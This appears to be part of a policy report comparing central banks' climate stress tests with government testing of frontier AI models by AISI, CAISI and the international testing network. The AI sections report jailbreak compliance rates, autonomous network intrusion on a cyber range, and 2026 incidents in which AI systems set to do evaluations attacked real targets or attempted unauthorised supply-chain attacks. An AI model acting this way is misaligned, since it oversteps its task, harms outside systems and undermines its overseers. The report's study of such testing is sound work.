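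In both cases, the duties were binding because of law outside the tests. For climate risk, the ECB relied on a general duty that banks already had and on its existing power to issue orders. For cyber risk, EU legislators passed a new law. A supervisor enforcing a general duty can act bank by bank without waiting for legislation, but it has to defend its reading of that duty if a bank goes to court. A specific law avoids much of that dispute but takes longer to pass.

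Firms also had years to learn what the authorities wanted. Three years passed between the climate guide and ABANCA's binding decision, and more than six between the first version of TIBER-EU and the application of DORA. In both cases, supervisors already knew the firms and could see which ones were making progress, and the ECB could reserve its climate penalties for the few that weren't. This was probably fairer than imposing untested rules on everyone at once, but it was slow. The first climate penalty came five years after the guide, for an assessment that the ECB had wanted by March 2023.

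## Why the sequence stopped in the United States and slowed in the United Kingdom

When the ECB announced its first climate penalty in November 2025, American regulators had just withdrawn their joint climate principles for large banks. The Bank of England had published its expectations more than a year before the ECB's guide, but was still revising them. The Bank and the Federal Reserve had each run an exercise much like the ECB's and found similar gaps in banks' data and models.

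### The American withdrawal

The Federal Reserve released the summary of its 2023 climate pilot on 9 May 2024 (Federal Reserve, 2024) and seems not to have announced a second exercise, even in the eight months before the change of president. The follow-up that AFP (2024) reported when the summary came out was the banks' own plans to collect more data. More than two years after the release, the Federal Reserve's *Climate Scenario Analysis Exercise Results* (2024) still listed only the 2023 pilot.

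American supervisors briefly had a standard they could have used to judge banks. In October 2023 the Federal Reserve issued principles for managing climate risk at large financial institutions, together with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. But the Federal Reserve had already promised that the pilot would have no supervisory implications.

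On 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump's second inauguration, the Federal Reserve left the NGFS, the network whose scenarios all three exercises had built on. Its only stated reason was that the network's work had spread to issues outside the Board's statutory mandate (Federal Reserve, 2025). The governors voted 5–0 with two abstentions (Yung, *Federal Reserve Withdraws From Climate Consortium*). The FDIC announced its exit four days later, also on mandate grounds (Mayer Brown, *Federal Reserve and FDIC Withdraw From the Network for Greening the Financial*, 2025).

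The decision fitted the Federal Reserve's position, held for years, that it was not a climate policymaker. Jerome Powell, its chair at the time, had said so repeatedly (Spotlight Nepal, 2025). Republicans in Congress had criticised its membership of the network, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Reserve says it will leave climate change organization* (2025). One of them, Andy Barr, had also attacked the pilot, which the Office of Congressman Barr's *Barr Releases Statement on the Federal Reserve Board's Summary of Vice Chair* describes as something that activists and the NGFS had been demanding from central banks.

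The NGFS said it regretted the Federal Reserve's decision to leave but respected it. According to Sustainable Investor's *US Federal Reserve Withdraws From NGFS*, the network also said the Federal Reserve had not sat on its steering committee or led any of its workstreams. The Federal Reserve could still have run another exercise with the network's public scenarios, but its withdrawal made that seem much less likely.

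The OCC abandoned the climate principles in March 2025, and on 16 October all three agencies withdrew them with immediate effect. According to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce withdrawal of principles for climate-related financial risk management* (2025), the agencies considered the principles unnecessary because existing safety and soundness standards require effective risk management. They also expected banks to address all material financial risks, including emerging ones. Reg Report's *Federal bank regulators rescind climate-related risk management principles* (2025) reports that the agencies also argued in their draft notice that the principles "could distract" banks from managing other risks.

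The concern about distraction is reasonable, since analysts studying hurricane risk have less time for commercial property. But the pilot gives grounds to doubt that the general standards were enough. They already applied in 2023, and banks still lacked basic facts about the buildings securing their loans and the insurance on them. The agencies could have argued that these gaps didn't matter because the risk to banks was small, but they didn't do so in their announcement, which cites no finding from the pilot. The ECB, by contrast, treated a similar general duty as grounds for issuing climate orders rather than as a reason to do without them.

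### What followed the CBES

More followed in the United Kingdom. In October 2022, five months after the results, the PRA wrote to chief executives with feedback on how firms were meeting its 2019 expectations. It found that some had made considerable progress but all needed to do more. It also told firms to explain in their internal capital assessments how they had satisfied themselves that they held enough capital for any material climate risks. If a firm could not, the PRA would consider further supervisory action.

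The Bank of England considered separately whether to change the capital rules themselves. It asked for research, received more than 60 submissions, held a conference and published its conclusions in a report in March 2023. The Bank acknowledged that it was uncertain whether banks and insurers had enough capital for future climate losses. But it changed no policy, and KPMG (2023) noted that the report contained no specific proposals or timetable.

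Much of the report dealt with time horizons. Supervisors mostly set capital requirements to cover unexpected losses over about a year, partly because a bank that suffers a loss needs roughly that long to raise new money. Climate losses may come much later, so some commentators wanted a longer horizon. They argued that a bank's requirement could jump suddenly if supervisors waited until a loss was a year away. They also argued that making banks hold capital for distant losses now would give them a reason to reduce the risk while there was still time.

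The Bank rejected the change. It saw no reason why a bank would need longer to recapitalise after a climate loss than after any other, and it thought stress tests could give warning of a sudden jump. A longer horizon would also have worsened the modelling problems, because the range of possible climate policies widens with each year ahead. It could have raised insurers' costs and led some of them to withdraw cover.

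Some commentators had also asked the PRA to immediately require more capital against loans to carbon-intensive energy companies. The PRA answered that the risk of these loans depended on government energy policies that were not yet clear, and that the loans might become riskier only after the period that capital requirements cover. It promised to keep the matter under review.

The Bank said it could not simply turn CBES results into requirements because the frozen balance sheets left out what a bank would do to reduce its risks over 30 years, and firms' modelling varied too much. It also ruled out another joint climate exercise "in the near-term", to give firms time to act on the feedback.

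That exercise has not taken place. The Bank of England's *Stress testing major UK banks and building societies*, last updated in October 2026, includes only one climate exercise in its timeline, the CBES. The Bank's November 2024 approach to stress testing replaced the two-yearly exploratory scenarios with exercises at no fixed interval, which could cover climate or other topics such as demographic change. According to the Bank's *System-wide exploratory scenario*, the next exploratory exercise, launched in December 2025, is about private markets, meaning companies' funding from investors outside the public stock and bond markets.

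Smaller climate projects continued. In 2025 the Bank and the PRA collected data from UK banks on climate-related credit losses. The Bank of England (2026) reports that banks could face such losses over the coming years, particularly if energy and carbon prices rose sharply. Its staff also estimated that a sudden repricing of bonds and shares to reflect climate risk could move markets about as much as recent episodes of market stress. This estimate begins to fill a gap in the CBES, which left out trading losses.

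On 3 December 2025 the PRA replaced its 2019 expectations on climate risk with a longer statement, SS5/25. It covers governance, risk management, scenario analysis, data and disclosure, with separate sections for banks and insurers. Firms had asked for more clarity, and none of the 59 consultation responses challenged the case for regulatory action, according to the PRA's *PS25/25* (2025). But SS5/25 updated expectations and did not create new rules, as the law firm BCLP stresses in *Enhancing banks’ and insurers’ approaches to managing climate-related risks*.

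The PRA also softened parts of its draft after firms commented. It had proposed that firms quantify the uncertainty in their data, but now expects them only to understand it. Firms with poor data no longer have to choose cautious proxies, only appropriate ones whose limits they know. Cautious proxies push estimates up, so the change reduces protection against the underestimates that Bank staff had found in the CBES.

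Firms had six months to compare their practices with the new statement and plan how to close any gaps. Several had asked for twelve months because they thought they might have to close the gaps within the six. The PRA clarified that they did not have to, and it set no common deadline for closing them.

### Slow progress or a stall

In supervision, at least, the United Kingdom has made slow progress. The PRA's expectations on climate risk are more detailed than in 2019, and the Bank of England has better tools of its own. James Talbot, a senior official at the Bank, described how climate was becoming part of its ordinary modelling and risk monitoring (Talbot, 2026, *Measure, Model, Tackle, Tailor*).

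The move from learning to binding duties has stalled. More than four years after the CBES results, the Bank has not repeated the exercise, introduced a capital requirement for climate risk or given a date for deciding on one. The PRA has announced no climate penalty. It may have pressed individual firms in private, or raised a bank's capital requirement for weak risk management, but outsiders can't see whether it has.

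The most important question is whether firms have become better at measuring the risk, and there is little public evidence on this. The ECB graded banks against the same scale in 2022 and 2024. The Bank has published nothing equivalent, and a second CBES would have been the obvious way to check whether the tenfold spread between estimates had narrowed. In June 2026 the Bank still described firms' progress as uneven and said they all had further work to do, which is much the same as what the PRA had told chief executives in October 2022.

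### Testing the explanations

Six explanations are plausible: a change of government, a weak legal mandate, the lack of a standard to judge findings against, the lack of a date for the next step, methods that did not improve, and evidence that the risk was smaller than people had feared. Three main cases are too few to prove any of these explanations, but some fit better than others.

| | Euro area | United Kingdom | United States |
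|---|---|---|---|
| Climate standard before the exercise | Yes, 2020 | Yes, 2019 | No |
| Supervisors could act on findings | Yes | Yes | No, according to the Federal Reserve |
| Deadlines after the exercise | Yes, for each bank | Only for a plan, from 2025 | No |
| Methods ready for a capital charge | No | No | No |
| New government hostile to climate work | No | No | Yes, from January 2025 |
| Outcome by late 2026 | Orders and two penalties | Updated expectations | Principles withdrawn |

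The change of government explains the American withdrawal better than anything else, but not completely. The two were close in time, and the law firm Cooley places the rescission of the principles among the Trump administration's steps to reduce the role of climate in regulation (*Federal Banking Regulators Rescind Guidance on Climate-Related Financial Risks*). However, the Federal Reserve had joined the NGFS during Trump's first term, also under Powell (ESG Today, *U.S. Federal Reserve Leaves Climate Risk-Focused Central Bank Coalition*). It had also announced no second exercise under Joe Biden, so the new government had little to cancel.

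This explanation does not fit Britain, where the Bank put off a second exercise in March 2023, more than a year before the government changed. The Treasury's annual letters to the Financial Policy Committee in 2024 and 2025 both highlighted the importance of climate scenario analysis, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report December 2025* (2025).

The Federal Reserve cited its mandate, but this explanation is weaker than it first appears. A central bank may well lack authority to promote a greener economy, but checking whether floods could cause a bank's borrowers to default is ordinary supervision. In their October 2025 announcement, the agencies themselves said they expect banks to address all material financial risks. The British authorities have, if anything, a firmer basis for climate work, since the PRA must promote the safety and soundness of firms and by law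 must also have regard to the UK's net-zero target where relevant. Yet that basis did not produce binding climate duties. A narrow mandate probably matters most politically, because it gives opponents of climate work an argument that a supervisor finds hard to ignore.

An existing standard is at most a necessary condition for moving from exploratory tests to binding orders. The Federal Reserve had no published climate standard for judging a bank's poor work when it designed its pilot, which could explain why the sequence stopped in the United States. But the PRA had one before the CBES and still did not go on to issue binding orders.

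Deadlines distinguish the cases more clearly. The ECB set them for each bank, whereas the Bank of England's March 2023 report contained none and its 2024 approach removed the regular two-year slot in which it might have run a second climate exercise. But a deadline alone isn't enough. In July 2020 the PRA told firms to fully embed their approaches to climate risk by the end of 2021, and many still hadn't when it wrote to them again in October 2022. No public penalty followed. The ECB backed its deadlines with a credible threat of daily penalties.

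The ECB set out its programme before it knew what the stress test would find, which made it harder to drop the later steps when the results proved unreliable. Setting dates therefore seems to have had some effect of its own, though it is hard to rule out that dates are only a sign of determination and that a supervisor that means to act will set them anyway.

A small pilot can lead to both a dated standard and a repeat exercise, as it did in Canada. The Bank of Canada and the country's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), reported in January 2022 on a pilot with six institutions. In March 2023, OSFI issued a climate risk guideline, B-15, which began to apply to the largest institutions in late 2024. It also ran a second, much broader exercise in 2024. However, the same party governed Canada throughout, so the case can't separate the effect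 of dates from that of political stability.

Immature methods explain why nobody introduced a general capital charge, but not why other duties differed, since the ECB's loss estimates were no better. Methods have also improved, and the NGFS, with the Bank's help, has published scenarios covering shorter periods, which suit banks' existing models better. There has been less progress on physical risk. In its 2026 disclosure, the Bank warns that its own estimates are especially uncertain because of problems with the research behind the latest long-term NGFS scenarios.

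Some evidence suggests that the risk turned out smaller than feared. The CBES suggested that firms could absorb the costs of the transition. In a later analysis of the banks that borrow from it, the Bank of England (2025) similarly found that transition risk could materially reduce their capital ratios but would not threaten their solvency. In the 2026 version, a climate shock lowers these banks' core capital ratio by 2 percentage points compared with a hypothetical world without climate risk.

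These results may have made a capital charge seem less urgent, but the Bank has not used them to argue that the risk is minor. Its 2026 disclosure describes climate risks as becoming "more proximate", and its deputy governor for financial stability, Sarah Breeden, gave examples of risks already emerging (Breeden, 2025, *Weathering the storm*). The American pilot could not have established how large the risk is, because the Federal Reserve published no estimate of total losses.

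Another likely influence in Britain is a general move towards lighter capital rules. When the Bank decided in 2024 to run its main capital test less often, it cited the burden on banks and the sector's competitiveness. On 2 December 2025, the day before the PRA published SS5/25, the Bank announced the first cut in British banks' capital requirements since the 2008 financial crisis, according to The Financial Express' *Bank of England sees greater financial risks from AI and lending* (2025). Norman's *Bank of England to relax capital rules despite risks warning* (2026) reports that the Bank proposed broader reforms to loosen the rules in July 2026. A new climate charge would have conflicted with this policy. The policy can't explain the choices of March 2023, but it may help explain why the Bank hasn't revisited them.

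Politics seems to explain most of the American withdrawal, although the pilot was also designed with no stage to follow it. In Britain, the lack of enforced deadlines best explains the missing duties on risk management, and unreliable loss estimates best explain the missing capital charge.

### Do exploratory exercises delay rules?

Critics of the Bank of England argued that it was using uncertainty as a reason to wait. The March 2023 report came out days after Silicon Valley Bank failed in the United States. Simon Youel of the campaign group Positive Money said there was "no time for further delay" and compared the Bank to the regulators who had missed that failure, according to edie's *Disappointing Bank of England delays climate risk related changes to frameworks*. Lukasz Krebel, an economist at the New Economics Foundation, a think tank, found it worrying that the Bank did not act even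 though it accepted that present actions would affect how serious the risks became.

Krebel's point is the harder one to answer. With most risks a supervisor studies, waiting does little harm except to prolong exposure to the risk. With climate, banks go on making long loans while the supervisor learns, and those loans help determine how large the banks' later losses will be and how much fossil-fuel infrastructure gets built. If the uncertainty will take decades to resolve, a supervisor that insists on resolving it first has in effect decided not to act.

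An exploratory exercise can add to the delay because it will almost always find gaps in data and models. If regulators treat those gaps as grounds for more learning, each exercise gives them a reason for the next delay. The Bank recognised part of this problem in its 2023 report, where it asked what burden of proof regulators should have to meet before acting under serious uncertainty, but it did not say what evidence would be enough.

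The history only partly supports the critics' charge that exploratory exercises delay binding rules. The euro area exercise did not delay binding duties. In the United States, it is doubtful that a climate rule would have arrived sooner, or survived 2025, without the pilot. The charge fits British capital policy best, but even there the CBES may not have caused the delay. Without it, the Bank would have had the same unreliable estimates and less evidence of how unreliable they were. There is also no good evidence that the Bank ran the exercise to postpone rules.

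Some people in finance had the opposite complaint, that supervisors were doing too much. Murray's *Bank of England warns climate risks to become 'persistent drag' on profitability* reports that in May 2022 Stuart Kirk, head of responsible investment at HSBC's asset management arm, complained about how much work regulators' climate demands created for him when markets were falling for other reasons. His complaint points to a serious defence of stopping. Supervisors and banks have limited staff, and an exercise is only worth running if it can lead an authority to do less as well as more. If every test had to end in a rule, authorities would be reluctant to test anything.

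The Bank's decision to keep the one-year capital horizon can be defended because the Bank asked for evidence, heard the arguments for a change, and published its reasons for rejecting them, which critics can dispute one by one. Most of the research submissions and conference speakers also agreed with the decision. The American agencies gave a reason for withdrawing their principles, but it didn't depend on anything the pilot had found, so it is hard to attribute their withdrawal to learning from the pilot.

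The Bank's failure to repeat the CBES is harder to classify. In 2023 it gave the sensible reason that firms needed time to absorb the feedback, but that reason has grown weaker each year. An authority could make such cases easier to judge by saying beforehand what would lead it to act or to stop. It might, for example, commit to considering a capital charge once banks' estimates for the same borrower agreed to within a factor of two. Banks could then avoid the charge by keeping their estimates apart, so the authority would also need a deadline after which it would use its own cautious estimate.

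## Government exercises on AI risk that carry no penalty

The British and American government bodies that test AI models have set no such threshold or deadline. They rely on developers to volunteer and impose no legal penalty on those whose models do badly. Financial authorities are planning exercises on how AI might affect banks, insurers and markets. Testing a model can show whether it can break into a company's network, but it takes a test of a bank to show whether customers could still pay their bills after someone used such a model against it.

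### Who tests the models, and on what terms

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body founded in November 2023, tests AI models before and after their release by frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. It relies on companies' goodwill, and only new legislation could give it that power.

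AISI publishes many of its results and names the models. In one recent comparison, leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI also gives away its evaluation software, Inspect, which several other national institutes have adopted.

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets measurement standards and is not a regulator. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute and in August 2024 signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major models before and after release. The Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025. Neither CAISI nor AISI can order a developer to hand over a model, unlike the European Commission, which has powers under the EU's AI Act.

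The current American terms are hard to describe because the government has kept them private. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS reported in September. A developer can read the terms if the government shares them, but outsiders can't check what the developer has agreed to. The climate exercises were much more open, since all three central banks published their instructions to participants.

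CAISI can also test open-weight models without anyone's permission. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, wording meant to get around a model's safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested for comparison.

### Seventeen days without access

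In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. It wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026) reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI.

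The White House then reversed its position. Developers can again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption lasted 17 days, a long time given that AISI may have only a few days with a model before its release.

A bank that refuses to join its supervisor's exercise remains under that supervisor's authority. AISI has no such authority over American developers. Promising them that a poor result will have no bad consequences doesn't help if taking part would cause them trouble with their own government.

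### Voluntary testing in December 2026

The interruption strengthened the case for a legal duty. On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, publicly called on developers to let independent researchers examine advanced models before release. She wanted this to become an established requirement, as safety assessment is in aviation and medicine. She put AISI's annual funding at £80 million and the world's annual spending on AI at more than £2 trillion, roughly 25,000 times as much.

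The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory testing the next day, as Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports. He argued that companies develop frontier AI mostly in the United States and China, so a British law would do little to restrain it and might leave Britain without access to technology it needs for its defence.

This difficulty is real because British organisations mostly rent AI through subscriptions and cloud services, and a developer that dislikes a British testing rule can delay its British launch. A legal duty would also not have settled the September dispute by itself, because a company facing a British order and a contrary American request would have had to defy one government or keep the model out of Britain. But the argument is weaker against a duty that only requires access for testing and does not let the government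 block a release. Developers would lose some time and confidentiality, which several already accept voluntarily.

For now, the government is pursuing an international agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office says Prime Minister Andy Burnham is offering AI companies AISI's help with independent evaluation and wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. One of its four proposed guardrails is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion. Burnham has kept open the option of acting at home before the negotiations end, but has set no date.

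### Joint tests by several institutes

Governments also test models together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in November 2024. Its members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Singapore, Japan and the European Union. In December 2025 it renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led its first joint test, a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The pilot covered academic knowledge, multilingual ability and a form of hallucination, in which a model makes up facts.

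The second exercise, in February 2025, is a better example of what such cooperation can reveal. Singapore's institute led it, and participants from eight other members joined, including Japan, Kenya, France and the UK. They wanted to know whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. Their report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describes the following steps:

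1. The participants chose two open-weight models and ten languages, from English and Mandarin to Kiswahili and Telugu.
2. They prepared more than 6,000 newly translated prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts at jailbreaking.
3. They gave the prompts to both models and collected the answers.
4. An AI model graded the answers, and human reviewers graded them too.

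The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and so did the reliability of the AI grader when compared with the human reviewers. The second finding is more troubling for anyone who wants to write a test into law. Suppose a model gives 20 harmful answers to 100 prompts in Telugu and 15 to the same prompts in English. If the AI grader catches every harmful answer in English but only half of those in Telugu, it will report 15 for English and 10 for Telugu, and Telugu will look safer even though its safeguards are weaker.

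The participants recommended translations that fit the local culture, clearer instructions for human reviewers and tougher checks on the prompts given to AI graders. A third exercise, reported in July 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on cybersecurity. Participants in this exercise said they cared more about problems with the test methods than about the models' scores.

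Two competent teams can also reach different verdicts on the same model. The American and British institutes both tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024. In the American tests, o1 solved 45% of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model. The British team used its own mixture of public and private challenges, and found that o1 did worse than the best comparison model on tasks at what it called apprentice level. Because the challenges were different, both results could be correct. But a rule restricting any model that scored above its predecessors would have applied to o1 in the United States and not in Britain.

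Like the climate exercises, these use common tasks and treat disagreement as something to learn from, but the participants are the testers rather than the developers. The network's multilingual test used models that anyone can download, so it needed no cooperation from the models' developers and did not show how open those developers are.

### The Zero Energy test

AISI's most striking recent result comes from Zero Energy, a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network that a model has to break into by itself. It imitates the network of an invented company doing sensitive research. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the aim as testing whether models can find and exploit a route through a well-designed network in which nobody has deliberately planted one. AISI's earlier ranges contained planted weaknesses.

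AISI built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI then tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled. The results below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
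|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Both Astra models did original security research, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools.

But a misconfiguration in the test gave the models more initial access to the company's internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they were roughly in the position of an attacker who already has a foothold inside. AISI therefore learned a lot about how well the models move through a network and much less about whether they could have got in from outside.

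Repeating the test could not correct this, because the misconfiguration gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same advantage in every run, just as a faulty damage estimate affects every bank that uses it. If the model's true success rate under these conditions were 78%, it would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time, so a much lower rate is hard to believe. But that calculation accounts only for chance, not for the misconfiguration.

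AISI disclosed the error and plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. The episode is a good argument for exploratory testing while methods are immature. If a law had made GPT-6.2 Astra's release depend on whether it could break in from outside, OpenAI could reasonably have contested the result. The regulator would then have had to repair the range and test again while the company waited. Because the test carried no penalty, AISI could publish a useful but flawed result and explain the flaw.

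Flawed tests can still justify some action. OpenAI had rated the model "Critical" for cyber risk, the highest category in its safety framework, and AISI said its results supported that rating. A model that can take over a hardened network from an initial foothold is dangerous even if nobody has measured how easily it can gain that foothold.

### What else the tests showed about methods

A failure in these tests is weaker evidence of what a model can do than a success. AISI acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved the range with more time, more computing or different instructions, and for that reason called its results "a floor, not a ceiling". Climate exercises had a similar bias toward low estimates, since Bank of England staff mostly estimated larger losses than firms had submitted.

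AI tests also become too easy quickly. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for some time, but the models solve it the first time it was used. No model had completed the institute's smaller, weakly defended range until April. Once two models succeed every time, their success rates no longer show which is more capable, so AISI has to compare time and cost instead. A climate supervisor can spend two years on an exercise and still learn something current, but an AI tester who took that long would be testing for abilities that models had acquired long before.

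For this test, AISI disabled the safeguards to measure what the models can do, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could get them to do. No security team was watching the network and trying to stop the attack. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, which leaves an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search through. Nobody yet has a reliable way to adjust for these differences when estimating the danger to a real company.

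Testing an AI system can itself be dangerous. In several incidents in 2026, AI systems that had only been told to complete a cybersecurity evaluation attacked real targets outside it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) cites an incident report of its own among these cases. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) therefore used other AI models to simulate the entire scenario, so that nothing GPT-6 Astra did could reach a real computer. GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. The simulation made the test less realistic, because a model that suspects it is in a simulation may behave differently.

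In a late-November letter quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. AISI does not claim that better testing alone would solve the problem.

### How open the developers have been

OpenAI gave AISI considerable access for the Zero Energy test. From 10 to 13 November, AISI worked with a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra that lacked the cyber safeguards public users face. OpenAI says it launched the model with tighter safeguards for high-risk cyber help and extra vetting of users who want fuller access. AISI published its findings, which were unflattering to OpenAI, on 1 December, two weeks after the launch.

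AISI has so far put only one developer's models through Zero Energy, though it plans to include other companies' models. The September interruption showed that even developers with a record of cooperation may hold back a model. Because developers choose whether to take part, the published tests probably make the industry look more open than it is.

The tests also reveal little about what developers know and don't say. Climate supervisors could see how competent firms were because the firms made the estimates themselves. In an AISI test, the government makes the estimates and the developer mainly supplies the model. The result therefore depends less on the developer's candour, which is a considerable advantage. But AISI can't learn from a cyber range whether the developer would have found the same abilities, who in the company would have heard about them, or whether anyone had the authority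 to delay the release.

### Testing firms that are exposed to AI

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat customers, run stress tests to prepare firms for a market shock caused by AI. More than three-quarters of British financial firms were already using AI. The committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, thought the regulators were exposing consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm by waiting to see what happened.

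The Bank now plans to include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). Operational resilience is a firm's ability to keep providing services such as payments when its systems fail. The test will examine how firms and the sector as a whole would respond to an AI-related disruption and restore services, and how the disruption would affect financial stability.

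The Bank ran cyber stress tests in 2022 and 2024 as learning exercises that firms could not pass or fail. In 2022, it asked how participants would cope if an attack corrupted the data in a retail payment system. The 2027 test will probably have no pass mark either, although the Bank could still follow up on weaknesses through ordinary supervision.

It is unclear how much the committee influenced the Bank. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, has said AI has been a very big issue for it "in terms of cyber" since the spring, when AISI first saw a model complete one of its ranges. In July the Bank set up a forum where financial firms with access to advanced models exchange information with regulators, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate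 or high impact on their risks within two years. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, says recent incidents had illustrated how hard AI agents are to control.

A separate exercise, scheduled for December 2026, will test how the authorities would coordinate if several incidents involving frontier AI happened at the same time. The climate exercises had no equivalent. This test fills a gap, because banks that recover well individually may still suffer if regulators give them conflicting instructions.

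The Bank is also considering AI as the subject of its next system-wide exploratory scenario, according to people familiar with the discussions cited in Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI’s Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). It has not decided and may choose another subject. Its current system-wide exercise, on private markets, already includes a fall in the value of AI companies, but officials now also worry about cyberattacks and trading by AI agents.

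Trading needs a system-wide exercise more than any other subject. A fund that plans to sell £500 million of bonds in a crisis can reasonably expect to find buyers. But if 40 such funds use AI agents that react to the same signal in the same way, they will try to sell £20 billion at once, and the price will fall much further than any of them had assumed. No fund could discover this from its own figures. The Bank set a good precedent in its second round of climate questions, when it told firms to assume that their competitors were doing the same as they were.

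### How they compare with the climate exercises

The AI exercises have some of the features that made the climate exercises useful, but not all of them, and each lacks something different.

| | Climate exercises | AISI's Zero Energy test | Network's multilingual test | Bank of England's 2027 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common scenario | Yes, though the Federal Reserve left much to the banks | Yes, but only OpenAI's models so far | Yes, the same types of harm in ten languages | Planned |
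| Standard template | Yes, for each firm to complete | None for developers | Shared prompts and grading | No details yet |
| Peer comparison | Between firms | Between one developer's models | Between languages, models and graders | No details yet |
| Published lessons | Yes, without firm-level results | Yes, with models named | Yes | General findings after earlier tests |
| Stated next step | Yes from the ECB | A redesigned range | More work on methods | None announced |

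The most important thing missing is probably a standard template for developers. AISI could ask developers to voluntarily answer a common questionnaire, like the ones banks completed, and compare how they test their own models. It could do this before its cyber ranges become reliable.

Publishing results by name gives a developer a reason to improve its safeguards even without a fine, because customers and critics can see how each model performed. It also gives a developer that expects to do badly a reason to refuse the next test. AISI could publish the results for each model but keep a developer's account of its own weaknesses private, as the climate supervisors did with banks.

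The Bank of England is better placed than AISI to turn lessons into duties. British rules already require large financial firms to keep important services running within limits they set for themselves, and the Bank can judge what it learns in 2027 against those rules. It and the other financial regulators are consulting until 26 February 2027 on how existing requirements apply to cyber risk, without adding new ones. AISI has no rule to judge developers against and no power to enforce one. If GPT-6.2 Astra's successor solves the redesigned range from outside the network, AISI can publish that result too, but OpenAI would decide what to do about it.

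## AI laws that took effect before test methods settled

Some AI developers have had legal duties in the European Union since August 2025 and in California since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Legislators passed these laws while test methods were still immature. This partly reverses the sequence the ECB followed on climate, where a guide and an exercise came before binding orders.

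The American laws largely avoid this problem by requiring disclosure rather than good test scores. The table shows what each law requires of the largest developers and includes a federal bill that Congress has not passed. A safety framework is a developer's written procedures for assessing and managing catastrophic risks.

| | Publishing | Reporting serious incidents | Outside test or audit | Acting on results |
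|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Summary of training content | Yes | If the Commission demands access | Yes, by reducing serious risks |
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework and model reports | Within 15 days | No | Only as the developer's own framework promises |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety framework and model reports | Within 72 hours | No | Only as the framework promises |
| Illinois | Safety framework and model reports | Within 72 hours | Yearly audit of compliance | Only as the framework promises |
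| Federal bill | Nothing | No | Yes, by the Department of Energy | No |

### The European Union's year of duties without fines

The EU AI Act's duties for new general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Omnibus, a recent amending law, postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change the August 2026 start of enforcement for general-purpose models, according to the law firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

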